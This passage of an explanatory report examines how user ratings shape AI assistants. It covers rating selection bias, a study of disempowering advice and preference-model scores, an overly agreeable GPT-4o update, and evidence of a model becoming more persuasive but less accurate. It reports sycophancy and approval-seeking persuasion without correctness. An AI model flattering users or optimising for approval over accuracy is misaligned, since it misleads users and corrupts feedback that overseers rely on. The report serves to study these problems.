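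Rating a conversation is optional, which makes it hard to compare ratings across different uses of an assistant. Suppose 70% of users are satisfied with coding help and 70% are satisfied with personal advice. If 2% of coding users leave a rating, whether or not they are satisfied, 70% of those ratings will be thumbs-up. If 4% of satisfied users rate personal advice, out of gratitude, but only 2% of dissatisfied users do, 82% of the ratings will be thumbs-up. Personal advice would look more popular than coding help even though the same share of users was satisfied with each.

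Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern within every subject area, so the mix of topics doesn't explain it, but timing might explain part of it. The overall thumbs-up rate rose from about 76% in October 2024 to 84% a year later, while conversations with disempowerment potential became more common. More of these conversations therefore came from months when ratings were generally high, but the researchers compared them with a single baseline for the whole period. The study also can't show how the same users would have rated a more careful answer.

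The researchers then tested whether a preference model (also called a reward model) would favour this kind of behaviour. They had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 prompts that might invite it, kept the 360 that proved most likely to do so, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each of those 32 times. They used a standard Anthropic preference model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Choosing the answers it scored highest did not substantially change the share that supported disempowerment. The preference model was thus less of a problem than the raw ratings would suggest, but it offered no reliable protection.

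One of the prompts shows how debatable the classification can be. A tired user who has a report due and hasn't eaten all day asks the assistant to "just decide for me". One answer tells the user to stop, eat and then work for 45 minutes. The other gives much the same advice but adds that the user knows their own situation best and asks what sounds doable. The study classes the first answer as disempowering, and the preference model scored it well above the second (0.84 compared with −0.14). Many people would also prefer the first answer, so high ratings for directive answers like this one are not evidence that users prefer bad advice.

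### Persuasion and correctness in shipped products

The earlier training experiments showed that rewarding approval can make a model more convincing without making it more correct. The companies describe related problems, but none reports measuring this effect in a product. GitHub found that pursuing a higher acceptance rate could favour short suggestions. OpenAI found that its model had become too agreeable, but it didn't report that the model gave more wrong answers or changed more people's minds. An assistant that endorses whatever a user already thinks may strengthen a false belief without changing the user's mind. Sharma and colleagues showed that people rate some risky conversations favourably, but they didn't check whether Claude's advice was correct or whether training on ratings had led Claude to give it.

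The closest evidence about released models comes from Hackenburg and colleagues, who compared two versions of GPT-4o and found the newer one more persuasive and less accurate. Both versions predate the April update, though, and the comparison can't show whether training on approval caused the difference.

A company could test for this trade-off directly by training two versions of an assistant that differ only in how much weight user ratings receive in training, then having people consult them on questions with known answers. If people adopted answers more often from the version trained with more weight on ratings, but that version was right no more often, the result would support what the small-scale experiments suggest.

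### User signals among several

The companies still use feedback despite these problems. OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and that the company also rewards models for being correct, helpful and safe and for following its published principles. Users often know things that no test covers, such as whether an answer addressed their question or whether a suggestion appeared at a bad moment. Feedback also helped expose the faulty GPT-4o update, because users' reactions were among the signals OpenAI monitored in the two days after the release.

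Reading users' feedback can be more informative than averaging it. GitHub learned from comments that some programmers found its edit suggestions too eager while others wanted more of them, a difference that an overall acceptance rate would not have shown.

Adding more measures helps most when they don't all depend on the user's opinion. Acceptance, retained characters and thumbs ratings can all rise if users overlook the same mistake. GitHub's automated tests can catch some of those mistakes because they run the code. No such test exists for many of the questions chat assistants answer, so companies have to rely more on experts who look for the faults that users tend to like.
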